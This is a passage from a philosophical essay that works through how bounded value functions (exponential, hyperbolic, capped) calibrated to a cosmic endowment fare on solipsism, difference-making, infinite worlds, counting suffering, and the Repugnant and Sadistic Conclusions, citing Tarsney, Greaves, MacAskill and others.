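Someone who wants a low bound on the value of the whole universe can keep the value function from becoming linear in practice by choosing the exponential curve or tanh. With tanh, the value in the rest of the universe makes us more cautious. Humanity's contribution is small compared with the universe, but that makes the function nearly linear only if the curve becomes straighter as the total grows, and not all bounded curves do.

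### Worlds where little else exists

The exponential curve has a different problem when we don't know B. Uncertainty about B still changes nothing if our options would have the same effects whatever B is, but their effects probably vary with B. For example, we might have the whole affectable universe to ourselves if we are alone, and only a share of it if we aren't.

The factor e^(−B/k) then acts as a weight on each possibility. With k = E, a world where B is 0 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one where B is 10E. Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that B is 0 and a 99% chance that it is 10E. After allowing for these probabilities, saving one life if we are alone is worth as much as saving about 220 lives if we aren't. We would have to plan almost entirely for a situation we think is very unlikely. The hyperbolic curve has a milder version of the problem, since for small changes the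 weights of the same two worlds differ by a factor of about 120.

In an extreme case, average utilitarianism can favor selfishness because of a tiny chance that nobody else exists. Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, describes Ava, who gives solipsism, the hypothesis that she is alone, a probability of one in a billion. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give 1,000 units each to 1,000 other people. If 10^18 individuals exist, the generous option raises average welfare by 10^-12 and the selfish one by 10^-18. But if Ava is alone, the selfish option raises the average by one unit, so even at one in a billion its expected value is 10^-9, a thousand times that of the generous option.

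A billionth may be too low a probability for solipsism. Tarsney reasons that we should give a probability of at least 1% to known theories on which our ordinary picture of reality is badly wrong, and that few of these are far more plausible than solipsism. The problem also arises without solipsism. Suppose an average utilitarian thinks there is a 1% chance that only 10^20 individuals will ever exist and a 99% chance that 10^50 will. The same improvement in someone's welfare matters 10^28 times as much in the smaller world, after allowing for its lower probability.

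One of Tarsney's examples is closely related to the bounded functions discussed here. It multiplies average welfare by a hyperbolic function of population size, with a scale of a billion people. On this view, someone who gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion, and who thinks that 10^22 individuals exist if it is false, should still give their own interests at least 10,000 times as much weight as anyone else's.

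A bounded function of the total good is vulnerable to solipsism only if B is much larger than k. If we give solipsism a probability of one in a billion, our own interests count at least twice as much as anyone else's once B exceeds about 21k on the exponential curve or about 32,000k on the hyperbolic one. For example, if B is 150E and the curve is exponential, solipsism has almost no effect when k = 10E, but when k = E it makes our own interests count about 10^56 times as much as a stranger's. A larger k helps, but only until we find that the universe contains more good than we thought.

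*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* replies with the self-indication assumption, on which a hypothesis becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it implies. Solipsism then becomes less probable by the same factor that makes it matter more to an average utilitarian. This reply doesn't work for the exponential curve, because a world with 11 times as many observers becomes only 11 times as probable, which can't offset a factor of 22,000. The assumption also favours universes with infinitely many people, whose average welfare we almost certainly couldn't change.

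### Bounding the difference instead

If the bound applies only to the difference we make, neither a large B nor uncertainty about it changes the curve. But this view can favour an option that gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose B is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and we can choose between two acts.

| | If B is 0 | If B is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act A, change | +5 | +5 |
| Act A, total | 5 | 15 |
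| Act B, change | +16 | −5 |
| Act B, total | 16 | 5 |

Act A leaves the universe with a total of 5 or 15, and act B leaves it with 5 or 16, each with probability 1/2. Act B therefore stochastically dominates act A, and any function that increases with the total ranks it higher. The ranking reverses under an exponential function of the difference each act makes, with k = 10 and losses counting as much as equal gains. A change of +5 is then worth 3.9, +16 is worth 8.0 and −5 is worth −3.9. Act A always adds 5, so its expected value is 3.9. Act B is equally likely to add 16 or subtract 5, so its expected value is only 2.0.

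The difference-making view goes wrong here because it depends on which change goes with which background. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that someone who simply wants the world to be better shouldn't care about this. In their example, the background is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One option adds 10 either way, for a total of 20 on heads and 10 on tails. Another adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, for a total of 10 on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails. The second option's totals stochastically dominate the first's, but anyone averse to risk in the difference they make will choose the first if the excess over 20 is small enough. If they value that difference on the exponential curve with k = 10, they will choose the first however much the second adds on tails.

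Calibration makes these mistakes smaller relative to the stakes. Consider a choice, with k = 10E, between adding 45% of the endowment for certain and an even chance of adding 90%, where the background varies as in the coin example. The gamble should be better if its prize is even slightly above 90%, but on the difference-making view the prize has to be above about 92%. This distortion is negligible for small choices, but in this one it could mean passing up the resources of about 400 million galaxies.

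Conflicts with stochastic dominance also become more common when we are very uncertain about the background. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) shows that, given enough such uncertainty, many gambles that maximise expected value stochastically dominate the alternatives. A bound on the difference can therefore lead us to turn down gambles that any increasing function of the total would favour, provided the function's expected values exist. For the exponential curve, which has no lower bound, they may not exist if vast amounts of background suffering are likely enough.

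Greaves and colleagues raise a separate problem about groups. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe programme and a risky one. The safe programme saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing a tenth of a life. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. If each donor applies an exponential function with k = 10 lives to the difference they make themselves, both choose the safe programme. Together they do the equivalent of saving 3.8 lives, but they would have saved four for certain if both had chosen the risky programme.

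Civilisations could make the same mistake. Suppose a million of them each have an endowment of E and set k = E. Each can either use half its endowment for certain or take a gamble with a 60% chance of using all of it and a 40% chance of extinction. On the exponential curve, each should refuse, because the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is above about 62%. But if the gambles are independent and they all accept, the universe will almost certainly contain about 20% more good than if they all refuse.

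The donors could avoid this by applying the bound to the difference they make together. But there is no obvious reason to stop at two donors, or at one civilisation. Greaves and colleagues suspect that this reasoning leads back to caring about the value of the world itself.

They don't conclude that caring about our own difference is always wrong. People may want their lives to be meaningful, and making a difference may be part of that. This defence doesn't help much with a calibrated function, which is supposed to rank prospects by how good they are, whoever brings them about.

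*Better difference-making views* suggests a more technical repair, which is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which change goes with which background. In the first example, the sorted totals are 0 and 10 for doing nothing, 5 and 15 for act A, and 5 and 16 for act B. The differences from doing nothing are then 5 and 5 for act A, and 5 and 6 for act B, so act B is better. But under most of the repairs in the post, adding a third option can change how the first two compare, and these repairs may favor long shots even more strongly than risk neutrality does.

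### Infinite worlds

If the universe is infinite, the choice between the two kinds of bound becomes harder to avoid. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) argues that the universe probably is infinite and, if so, contains infinitely many happy lives and infinitely many unhappy ones. We can change only a finite number of them. Adding a finite amount to an infinite one leaves it the same size, so a theory that adds up all the good and bad seems to imply that nothing we do makes the world better or worse. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis.

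Bounding the value function doesn't solve the problem of valuing an infinite universe. If the good is infinite and the bad finite, the universe's value is at the bound whichever option we choose. If both are infinite, their total is undefined, so the function has no input.

We could still rank our options by what they would achieve if the universe were finite. A bound on the value of the whole universe does this automatically when the good might be infinite but the bad could not be, because the infinite possibilities then contribute the same value to every option. Bostrom considers a similar rule and finds it disturbing that the wrongness of genocide should depend on a small chance that the universe is finite.

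Ignoring infinite worlds can also distort more ordinary decisions. In one of Bostrom's cases, a research council can fund either physicists studying a theory in which the universe is infinite or physicists studying one in which it is finite. Funding the correct theory does more good, and the first group's application is slightly stronger. But if only finite worlds affect the choice, the council should fund the second group.

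Tarsney and Thomas suggest treating an infinite background as the limit of ever larger finite ones. We would compare two infinite worlds that differ only finitely using the theory that emerges in that limit. The hyperbolic curve becomes linear because its scale, k + B, grows indefinitely with B, so the bound disappears and fanaticism returns. The exponential curve keeps its shape and scale at every B, so gains remain bounded in the limit. But we would then be ranking worlds only by the changes we make to them.

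Bostrom discusses a more direct way of doing this, counting only the effects that our acts cause. One drawback is that we could then have a duty to do good even when it doesn't improve the world as a whole. Another is that we can't be certain our effects are finite, and if there is any chance that we could affect infinitely many lives, the expected size of our effects is undefined. A bound of k on the difference we make solves part of the second problem, since a chance p of an infinitely good change is then worth at most pk. It doesn't help if we might cause infinite amounts of both good and bad. Bostrom also argues against excluding everything beyond the reach of light, because we would have to ignore effects there even if we came to think them likely.

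### Whose reach sets the scale

Setting the scale from the cosmic endowment suits a view that values only the difference we make, because the endowment is roughly the largest difference our civilisation could make. It is less clear why the endowment should set the scale if we value the whole universe, most of which we cannot reach.

Suppose the rest of the universe contains 150E. On the exponential curve with k = 10E, the universe's value is within 0.00003% of the bound before we do anything. On the hyperbolic curve, the effective scale is 151E if k = E and 160E if k = 10E, so the calibration hardly matters. We could calibrate k to the whole universe instead, but nobody knows an upper limit on its size. A calibrated function therefore works as intended only if little else of value exists, or if we apply it to something smaller than the universe.

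The bounded value function could apply to the total value in the affectable universe, including whatever other civilisations do there. Good outside this region would not affect our choices, and good inside it would count the same whoever produced it. This approach avoids violating stochastic dominance when the uncertain background lies inside the region, but when the background lies outside, it still ranks act A above act B in the earlier example.

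Tarsney and Thomas also show that people who evaluate only their own causal future can work against each other, even if they share a theory and the same information. Suppose two people want to maximise average welfare in their own future. The first chooses between creating someone at welfare level 0, who will be gone before the second acts, and creating someone at level −1, who will live later. The second then chooses between creating three people at level 5 and one at level 6.

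If the first person makes the better choice and creates the person at level 0, the second will create one person at level 6 rather than three at level 5, because that gives a higher average. The average in the first person's future is then 3. If the first person creates the unhappy life instead, the second will create three people to dilute it, which raises that average to 3.5. The first person therefore creates the unhappy life, even though both would have preferred the person at level 0 followed by the three at level 5. A bound on the affectable universe creates the same potential for conflict, since that region depends on where we are and shrinks as we wait.

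Measuring the difference we make also requires a baseline, which Greaves and colleagues grant only for the sake of argument. If the baseline is extinction, a civilisation's difference can be as large as E, and the function's curvature may matter. If the baseline is what would happen without one person's donation, the difference is usually so small compared with k that the function is linear. The same bound could therefore make humanity as a whole cautious without affecting the individual choices that determine what humanity does.

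If we measure the difference we make against extinction, the baseline still depends on whether other civilisations would use the resources we leave behind. If they would have settled the same galaxies just as well, we make almost no difference by getting there first, even if we fill those galaxies with flourishing lives.

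## Counting good and bad together or apart

The calculations so far treated the future as a single quantity of good, but any real civilisation would probably also contain some suffering. Let g be the total good in a world and b the total bad, measured so that one unit of each cancels out on the linear scale. Let V be one of the bounded curves described earlier, with its mirror image below zero, so that V(−x) = −V(x). The two methods of including bads from the first section are then:

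- **Joint counting**, which transforms the net total: V(g − b)
- **Separate counting**, which transforms each total first: V(g) − V(b)

The table applies both methods to the pair of worlds from that section, using the exponential curve.

| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, no bad |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, k = 2 | 1.98 | 1.84 |
| Separate, k = 2 | 1.20 | 1.84 |
| Joint, k = 100 | 8.61 | 4.88 |
| Separate, k = 100 | 8.52 | 4.88 |

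With k at 2, the two methods disagree about which world is better, but the disagreement ends once k is above about 4.

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to count good and bad separately. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, developed an early version called geometrism. It ranks everyone whose life is worth living from the best off down, and divides the welfare of the person in position i by r^(i−1), where r is a number slightly above 1. People whose lives are worse than nothing have their own list, starting with the worst off. The value of the world is the sum of the discounted welfare on both lists.

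Sider did not endorse geometrism, partly because of its implications for hermits. Suppose we create two hermits, one happy and one miserable, in a world where 5,000 ancient Egyptians were happier than the happy one and nobody was worse off than the miserable one. If r is 1.001, the happy hermit's welfare counts for less than 1% of its full amount, while the miserable hermit's counts in full. When good and bad are counted separately on a bounded curve, how much a unit of good matters compared with a unit of bad always depends on how much of each already exists, whereas under joint counting the two units always cancel.

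### How much bad a great future could contain

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future. Suppose one common-sense utopia has half of all possible value, and good and bad are symmetrical. A star system's worth of suffering then has half of all possible disvalue. A civilisation spanning 10^22 star systems could make all but one perfect and still fall short of being mostly great, because its good can't exceed the ceiling and the one bad system takes away half. One part in 10^22 of the world's wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

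The sensitivity is worse if suffering matters more than happiness. MacAskill tentatively estimates that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bads deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. On the exponential curve, one bad star system would then leave the civilisation with 6% of all possible value at a weight of 4, and 0.1% at a weight of 10.

With k = E, this sensitivity disappears, because the same star system's worth of suffering is only 10^-22 of the scale. Under separate counting, a civilisation would have to put 24% of the endowment to bad uses to halve its value on the exponential curve, or 23% on the hyperbolic one, compared with 25% on a linear theory.

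MacAskill replies that a high bound, like a linear theory, makes great futures hard to reach because a civilisation would need to use much of the universe, and use it well. With k = E and the exponential curve, even a civilisation free of suffering would need to use 38% of the endowment to reach half the value of using all of it. That is demanding, but it no longer requires near-perfect purity.

Calibration works this well only if we start from zero. If the bound covers the whole universe, background good reduces the weight of any good we add, and background bad does the same for added bad. On the exponential curve, preventing a unit of bad is worth as much as creating e^(D/k) units of good, where D is the background good minus the background bad. Suppose the rest of the universe contains 150E of good and 100E of bad. With k = E, one unit of bad matters as much as 5 × 10^21 units of good,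 so tiny amounts of suffering again outweigh vast amounts of good. With k = 10E the ratio is 148, and on the hyperbolic curve with k = E it is only 2.2. Someone who counts good and bad separately on the exponential curve therefore has a strong reason to leave out the distant background.

Separate counting also requires us to decide what goes into each total. Sider sorts whole lives, so a headache in a wonderful life never enters the bad total. Forethought leans towards sorting experiences, which would include the headache. Under a low bound, headaches in a civilisation spread across 10^22 stars could push the bad total to its limit and cancel everything good about the civilisation, whereas under a cosmic bound they would matter roughly in proportion to how unpleasant they were.

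### When one star tips the balance

Joint counting allows for some suffering even under a low bound, but Moorhouse and MacAskill object to how it values worlds where good and bad nearly balance. Under joint counting, a world with a million galaxies of suffering and just enough galaxies of flourishing to cancel them is worth the same as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one more star raises the world's value to half of the maximum. They think such a small change in the balance should never turn a worthless future into an excellent one.

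With k = E, the extra star adds only 10^-22 of the scale. Raising a balanced world to half of the maximum on the exponential curve takes 0.69k of good, which is 69% of the endowment if k = E and almost seven endowments if k = 10E. The jump can still happen in much larger worlds. If 10^30 star systems of good balanced 10^30 of bad, adding 10^22 good ones would take the world from zero to 63% of the maximum with k = E, while changing its contents by only one part in 200 million. But 10^22 flourishing star systems are a vast amount of good by any ordinary standard, so it seems reasonable for them to make a large difference, and the objection is mainly a problem for low bounds.

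Separate counting avoids the jump but has a drawback. In the million-galaxy case under a low bound, the totals for good and bad are both already at their limits, so another star, or even another million galaxies of flourishing, would add practically nothing.

### Whether badness should have a limit

The mirrored curve has a lower bound of −k, and near that bound further suffering hardly reduces a world's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider any meaningful lower bound implausible for this reason. Under separate counting, if a world is close enough to the bound, adding a small good can justify adding any amount of suffering. Under joint counting, the problem arises with gambles. A world with a net total of 5k units of bad has a value of −0.993k on the exponential curve. Suppose a coin toss would either bring its net total to zero or multiply its suffering without limit. The toss has an expected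 value of −0.5k, which is higher than −0.993k, so we should accept it.

Forethought calls the first problem "cheap suffering", and argues that something similar affects every theory that combines a lower bound with expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain enormous suffering. We can do nothing or choose an act that adds one barely happy life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the existing suffering is close enough to the bound, such a theory implies that the act is better than doing nothing. Tobias Häberli, commenting on Forethought's proposal, objected that torture is just as bad for its victim when similar torture has already happened elsewhere.

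These cases are much rarer if k is set at a cosmic scale. On the exponential curve with k at 10^33 lives, about 28k of suffering must already exist before a trillion more miserable lives count for less than one such life in an empty world. With k = 10E, that is 276 times the suffering our civilisation could cause by using the whole endowment, though the universe as a whole might contain that much. The coin toss is a problem when k is smaller. If k = E, a civilisation that had filled the endowment with suffering would have a value of −0.63k, low enough to justify the toss. If k = 10E, its value would be only −0.10k, and it should refuse. This is another reason to set k well above E.

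Without a lower bound, the prospect of a terrible future can make extinction look attractive. Suppose that if civilisation survives, it will fill the endowment either with good or with an equal amount of bad. The table shows the probability of the bad future above which extinction is better. Each row uses the exponential curve above zero.

| Curve below zero | One utopia has half of all value | k = E | k = 10E |
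|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image, bounded at −k | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Straight line | 1.4 in 10^22 | 39% | 49% |
| Exponential formula continued | Practically zero | 27% | 48% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that joint counting without a lower bound may favour extinction, unless aliens would otherwise settle the same region and probably do worse. The table supports this when the upper bound is low. When the upper bound is calibrated, the straight line gives a figure close to the linear theory's 50%. If bads have ten times as much weight, the straight line gives 6% with k = E and 9% with k = 10E. The linear theory also gives 9%, so people who reject these figures are objecting to the weight on suffering rather than to the bound.

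A cosmic ceiling on good doesn't limit the weight of disasters larger than the endowment. Russell's definition of fanaticism also covers the view that, for any bad outcome, some tiny chance of a great enough disaster is worse. If there is a one-in-a-trillion chance of a physics that allows 10^50 utopias, the same physics might allow equally vast suffering. With no lower bound, that possibility would be as bad as 10^38 utopias are good, while the ceiling on good may be only 10^23. We would then have to devote nearly all our effort to preventing disasters that we think are physically impossible. Christiano's proof also works with an endless series of disasters, each more than twice as bad as the last, so a theory with a ceiling and no lower bound still faces the contradictions that motivated bounding value.

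Under separate counting, the lack of a lower bound causes trouble even when outcomes are certain. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek describe "Another Absurd Conclusion", in which a very good population becomes very bad merely because more groups just like it are added. If one life in ten billion is as bad as the others are good, and only the value of the good levels off, total value on the exponential curve peaks when the total good is about 23k and falls below zero at about ten billion times k. If one utopia has half of all possible value, the peak comes at 33 utopias, and a civilisation with such a utopia around each of 10^22 stars would be far worse than nothing. With k = E, the peak comes at 23 times as much good as our civilisation could produce. A mirrored lower bound would keep total value from becoming negative, but total value would still fall towards zero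 as the population grew.

The derivation of this result suggests limiting both good and bad, but the limits need not be equal. If good and bad are counted separately, a higher limit on good than on bad has a strange consequence. Suppose the limits are 200 for good and 100 for bad, and we keep adding bundles of ten units of bad and one of good. With exponential curves, ten bundles have a total value of about −53. After about 140 bundles, the total becomes positive, so the world counts as better than nothing even though each bundle is mostly bad.

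A higher limit on bad than on good implies instead that no amount of happiness could make up for enough suffering. *Against Negative Utilitarianism* quotes Simon Knutsson, who considers this position coherent, not defective. In his example, happiness is limited to a million units of value, so some suffering is too bad for any happiness to counterbalance. The paper objects to drawing any such line, since we could cool scalding water in tiny steps until it was only a slight inconvenience. But a limit on total happiness does not require a sharp break between kinds of pain. With k = E, the suffering that no happiness could outweigh would have to be at least as great as all the good our civilisation could ever produce.

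A lower bound is harder to justify without appealing to gambles. We can use physics to work out how much suffering is possible, but not whether the last torture matters less than the first. If good levels off because repetition adds little, we might expect repeated suffering to matter less too. Forethought compares a hell in which everyone suffers a different torture with one full of copies of the worst-off person, and MacAskill is only weakly inclined to think the varied hell is worse. A Forethought follow-up leaves the question open and offers a variant that treats all suffering as one type, so that variety makes no difference.

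### Multiplying average welfare by population

Another proposal is to multiply average welfare by a concave function of the number of people. If the average is negative, it is multiplied by the number of people instead, so the value is total welfare. Yew-Kwang Ng suggested the basic form, without the exception for negative averages. One version uses the concave function m(1 − e^(−n/m)) for a population of n, where m is a scale measured in people. The value is bounded above only if there is a limit to how good a single life can be.

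This proposal avoids the jump in nearly balanced worlds. In a world where a million galaxies of flourishing balance a million of suffering, there are about 10^18 star systems, using the earlier figures of 10^22 stars and 20 billion galaxies. Adding one utopia raises average welfare to about 10^-18 of a utopia's level, so the world is still worth almost nothing, even with a low ceiling. Small amounts of suffering aren't disastrous either, because the average falls by half only when a quarter of the population is as badly off as the rest are well off.

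However, the value changes abruptly when the average crosses zero. Suppose m is 1.44 times the population of a common-sense utopia, and people live around 10^22 stars. If their average welfare is 1% of a utopia's level, the world is worth about 0.014 utopias. If it is the same distance below zero, the world is worth −10^20 utopias. This makes extinction attractive at the same tiny risks as under the straight line in the table. Creating a happy person can also make the world worse by lowering the average, which is impossible under joint or separate counting.

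If m is ten times the number of people the endowment could support, the function is nearly linear for every population within our reach. The abrupt change disappears, and values stay within about 5% of total welfare. But the proposal still has no lower bound, so it gives the same unlimited weight to small chances of disasters beyond that scale.

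## What a bound costs in population ethics

Much of the interest in limiting the value of large populations comes from a problem unrelated to risk. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined ten billion or more people with excellent lives, and a far larger population whose lives are barely worth living, with little in them but potatoes and Muzak. Total utilitarianism implies that the larger population is better if it is large enough, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If each excellent life has a welfare level of 100 and each dull life a level of 1, ten billion excellent lives total 10^12, so total utilitarianism ranks more than a trillion dull lives as better.

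Cowen (2001), in *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion*, compares the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion with Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward in heaven justifies belief in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. In both arguments, we fix a drawback, either the poor quality of the lives or the low probability of the reward, and then choose a number large enough to make up for it. Despite this similarity, a bounded function of total value, such as the calibrated function, blocks only the gambles and not the Repugnant Conclusion.

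### Two ways to limit the value of numbers

If the calibrated function is a strictly increasing transformation of total wellbeing, it ranks outcomes that involve no risk exactly as total utilitarianism does. It therefore still implies the Repugnant Conclusion, however low the bound is. For example, on the exponential curve with k set to only 10^12, the ten billion excellent lives have 63% of the maximum possible value, while two trillion dull lives have 86%.

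The bound does affect how much better the dull population is. If the excellent population has a total of 10k and the dull one 20k, both are so close to the bound on the exponential curve that a 1 in 20,000 risk of extinction would make switching from the first to the second a bad idea. On the hyperbolic curve, the risk would have to be about 5%. Populations this large are far beyond our reach if k is above E, and for smaller ones the risk needed to rule out the switch is only slightly lower than under total utilitarianism.

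The capped line is an exception because it isn't strictly increasing. Once an excellent population has a total of k, no dull population is better, though a large enough one is equally good. Counting good and bad separately also matters, but only for a harsher version of the problem, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) describe it in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* as the claim that enough barely good lives, together with any number of terrible ones, can be better than an excellent population. On the exponential curve, if the excellent lives total k and the terrible ones total half of k, no number of barely good lives can make the mixed population better. Again, these totals are beyond our reach if k is 10E.

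The other way to limit the value of numbers is to let each added person count for less, as variable-value views do. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, proposed principles under which population growth has more value when the population is small. Ng's version multiplies average welfare by a function f(n) of the number of people. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, explain that a view of this form avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if and only if f has an upper bound. With f(n) = m(1 − e^(−n/m)), any number of dull lives at level 1 is worth less than m. Excellent lives at level 100 are worth 100 × f(n), so once there are slightly more of them than 1% of m, they are better than any number of dull lives.

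A third proposal, which Cowen and the philosopher Larry Temkin each suggested, is to cap the number of points that total wellbeing can contribute to a society's worth and let values such as justice and beauty contribute the rest. This can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion even if the total goes through a strictly increasing function, because the other values determine the ranking once extra wellbeing adds almost nothing. With a cosmic cap, however, the other values would have to be enormous. If k is at least 10^33 units, ten trillion dull lives contribute about 9 trillion units more than ten billion excellent ones. To make up the difference, the smaller society's advantage in the other values would have to be worth as much as 90 billion extra excellent lives.

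### What it takes to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion

On a variable-value view, a new person raises f(n) but may lower the average. In a large population with average welfare a, the addition improves the world only if the person's welfare is above:

a × (1 − n f′(n) / f(n))

Here f′(n) is the slope of f. In the exponential version, the threshold is 5% of the average when the population is a tenth of m, and 42% when the population equals m.

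Thresholds like these lead to what Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with lives worse than nothing can be better than adding people with good lives. For a population of m people with an average of 100, the threshold is about 42. Adding two people at level 10 is worse than adding one at level −10, because the two fall short of the threshold by a total of 64 units, while the one falls short by 52.

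Bossert and colleagues prove that the problem affects a much wider class of views, including some that measure welfare from a level other than zero. They assume that if more and more people at the same welfare level join a population, any inequality in the original group eventually stops mattering. Given that assumption, every view in the class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

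Sider's geometrism ranks people from best-off to worst-off and gives each successive person less weight. It avoids both conclusions by violating the assumption, since the best-off person keeps their full weight however many others there are. If each person's weight is r = 1.001 times the next person's, taking 100 units from the person ranked 5,000th to give one unit to the best-off person makes the world better, provided that everyone's life stays worth living. Arrhenius and colleagues object to such rules because they favor this kind of redistribution. A strictly increasing function of the total avoids the Sadistic Conclusion more simply, because adding a good life always raises the total.

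Someone who still prefers a variable-value view has to choose m, and the number of people who have lived so far, roughly 100 billion, limits the choice. The table shows how well off a new person must be to improve the world, given those past lives, and how many dull lives would be better than ten billion excellent ones if nobody else existed.

| m, in people | Threshold for a new life today, as a share of the average | Dull lives that would be better than ten billion excellent ones |
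|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 42% | No number |
| 10^12 | 4.9% | 5.3 trillion |
| 5 × 10^12 | 1% | 1.1 trillion |
| 10^33 | 5 × 10^-23 of the average | 1 trillion |
| Total utilitarianism | 0 | 1 trillion |

The view in the first row avoids the Repugnant Conclusion at the scale Parfit had in mind, but only by implying that many happy children born today make the world worse. If m is large enough to lower the threshold to 1%, the view needs only about 11% more dull lives than total utilitarianism does. Counting animals raises the m required. If the population includes the 6.6 × 10^17 wild mammals estimated earlier, keeping the threshold at 1% of the average takes an m of about 3 × 10^19.

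The last version of m in the table is ten times the 10^32 people who could live at one time around 10^22 stars. With this m, the view still formally avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because no number of dull lives is better than slightly more than 10^31 excellent ones. But 10^31 is a tenth of all the people the endowment could support at once, and for much smaller populations the view makes nearly the same trades between numbers and quality as total utilitarianism. Calibrating a variable-value view to physics therefore removes most of the reason for holding it.

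The Repugnant Conclusion may also be harder to escape than the usual definition suggests. Budolfson and Spears think the definition should include cases where others exist whatever we do. If 10^20 animals exist at level 0, adding ten trillion dull lives raises average welfare more than adding ten billion excellent ones, so even average utilitarianism favours the dull lives. According to Arrhenius and colleagues, all of the most commonly discussed theories that aggregate welfare have some implication of this kind. Budolfson and Spears infer that a theory can be plausible without avoiding the conclusion, while Arrhenius infers only that avoiding it under the broader definition is too much to require.

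Other philosophers, including R. M. Hare and Michael Huemer, accept the Repugnant Conclusion and try to explain away its apparent repugnance. If they are right, a function of the total is no worse for implying it. But a bounded function of the total still implies the conclusion, so the hope of avoiding it is not a reason to adopt one.

### Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens

Under average utilitarianism, whether we should have children can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems irrelevant. Jeff McMahan raised this kind of objection in 1981, and Parfit gave the Egyptian example in 1984. The objection appeals to separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice are irrelevant to it.

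Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, argue that restricting the comparison to people born at about the same time doesn't help. An ancient Mesoamerican had no more reason than we do to consider the Egyptians, who lived across an ocean nobody could cross. Parents also shouldn't delay a pregnancy to avoid a year when vast numbers of cicadas hatch, or consider the welfare of aliens too far away to contact.

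Someone can find these cases absurd without accepting full separability. Tarsney and colleagues mention a view that objects to inequality only between people with a significant relationship, such as belonging to the same political community. On this view, whether adding a person is good can depend on the other members of their community, which is at least not absurd in the same way. Full separability, combined with a few standard assumptions, leads to an additive theory. *No easy eutopia*, an essay in *Better Futures*, states that only linear views are separable in resources at large scales. Any bounded function must therefore make some choices depend on unaffected people, and it matters which people they are.

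If the value function is strictly increasing in the total, the ranking of our options can depend on the background, meaning the value our choice doesn't affect, only when there is risk. If the effects of having a child are certain and the child's life would be good, having the child is better whatever happened in Egypt or is happening in other galaxies. Saving a life is likewise always better than not saving it, other things being equal. On the exponential curve, even the ranking of gambles doesn't depend on the background if we know its value.

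The exponential curve can still give strange results when we don't know the background. Beckstead and Thomas think it obvious that creating a trillion times as many lives, with a trillion times the probability, is better in prospect whatever happens in other galaxies. But suppose a project to create one life would work only if a distant region is empty, while a project to create a trillion lives, a trillion times as likely to succeed, would work only if that region is full of good lives. On the exponential curve, the small project is better if the full region would contain more than about 55k of good. With k at 10E, that is 550 times what we could ever produce. We can't rule out that much good in a universe at least 150 times as large as the part we can reach. On the hyperbolic curve, the region would have to contain about a trillion times k.

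On a variable-value view, the value of a choice depends on people it doesn't affect, even when the choice involves no risk. Suppose m is 10^33. If the only other people are those who have lived on Earth so far, adding a child with practically any life worth living improves the world. If there are 10^32 other people, the child improves the world only if its welfare is at least 4.9% of their average. With 1.5 × 10^34 other people, the threshold rises to 99.9995% of the average, in line with the convergence on critical-level theories described earlier. So if we learned that distant aliens were numerous and slightly happier than us, having a happy child would make the world worse instead of better.

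Cowen raises a different objection to caps on the total, which is that our lives would lose nearly all their value if we discovered enough people on other planets. On the exponential curve with k at 10E, a background of 150E cuts the value of each life on Earth to about 3 × 10^-7 of its value in an empty universe. This doesn't change the ranking if welfare is all that matters, but it can if welfare competes with other values that keep their full weight, as in Temkin's proposal. Saving a billion lives would then count for no more against justice than saving about 300 lives would in an otherwise empty universe, or about 4 million on the hyperbolic curve.

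A cosmic scale answers the objection about ancient Egyptians, who are too few to make a noticeable difference, but not the one about aliens. Applying the function only to the affectable universe would exclude most aliens, though not those we might one day meet. Critics also cannot demand separability for every possible gamble, since Russell showed that this conflicts with stochastic dominance. Their objection is to how much the value of our choices can depend on people those choices don't affect. It is more serious for a variable-value view, which implies that distant strangers can affect whether it is good to have a child.

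### Gambles that are better for everyone

A bounded function of total welfare can conflict with ex ante Pareto, a problem that variable-value views partly avoid. Ex ante Pareto is the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better in expectation for everyone. Suppose there are N people, and N units of welfare equal k. They can either have 1 unit each for certain or toss a single coin that gives them all 2.1 units each or nothing. The coin toss gives each person 1.05 units in expectation, so ex ante Pareto implies that they should toss it.

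On the exponential curve, the certain option is worth k(1 − e^(−1)), or 0.63k. The gamble is worth half of k(1 − e^(−2.1)), or 0.44k. The function therefore ranks the gamble lower even though it is better for every person. Raising the prize wouldn't change the ranking, because a 50% chance of any prize is worth at most 0.5k.

How serious the conflict is depends on how much is at stake compared with k.

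| Certain total, as a share of k | Prize per person above which the coin toss is better |
|---|---|
| 100% | No prize is enough |
| 50% | 3.1 units |
| 10% | 2.11 units |
| 1% | 2.01 units |
| On a linear theory | 2 units |

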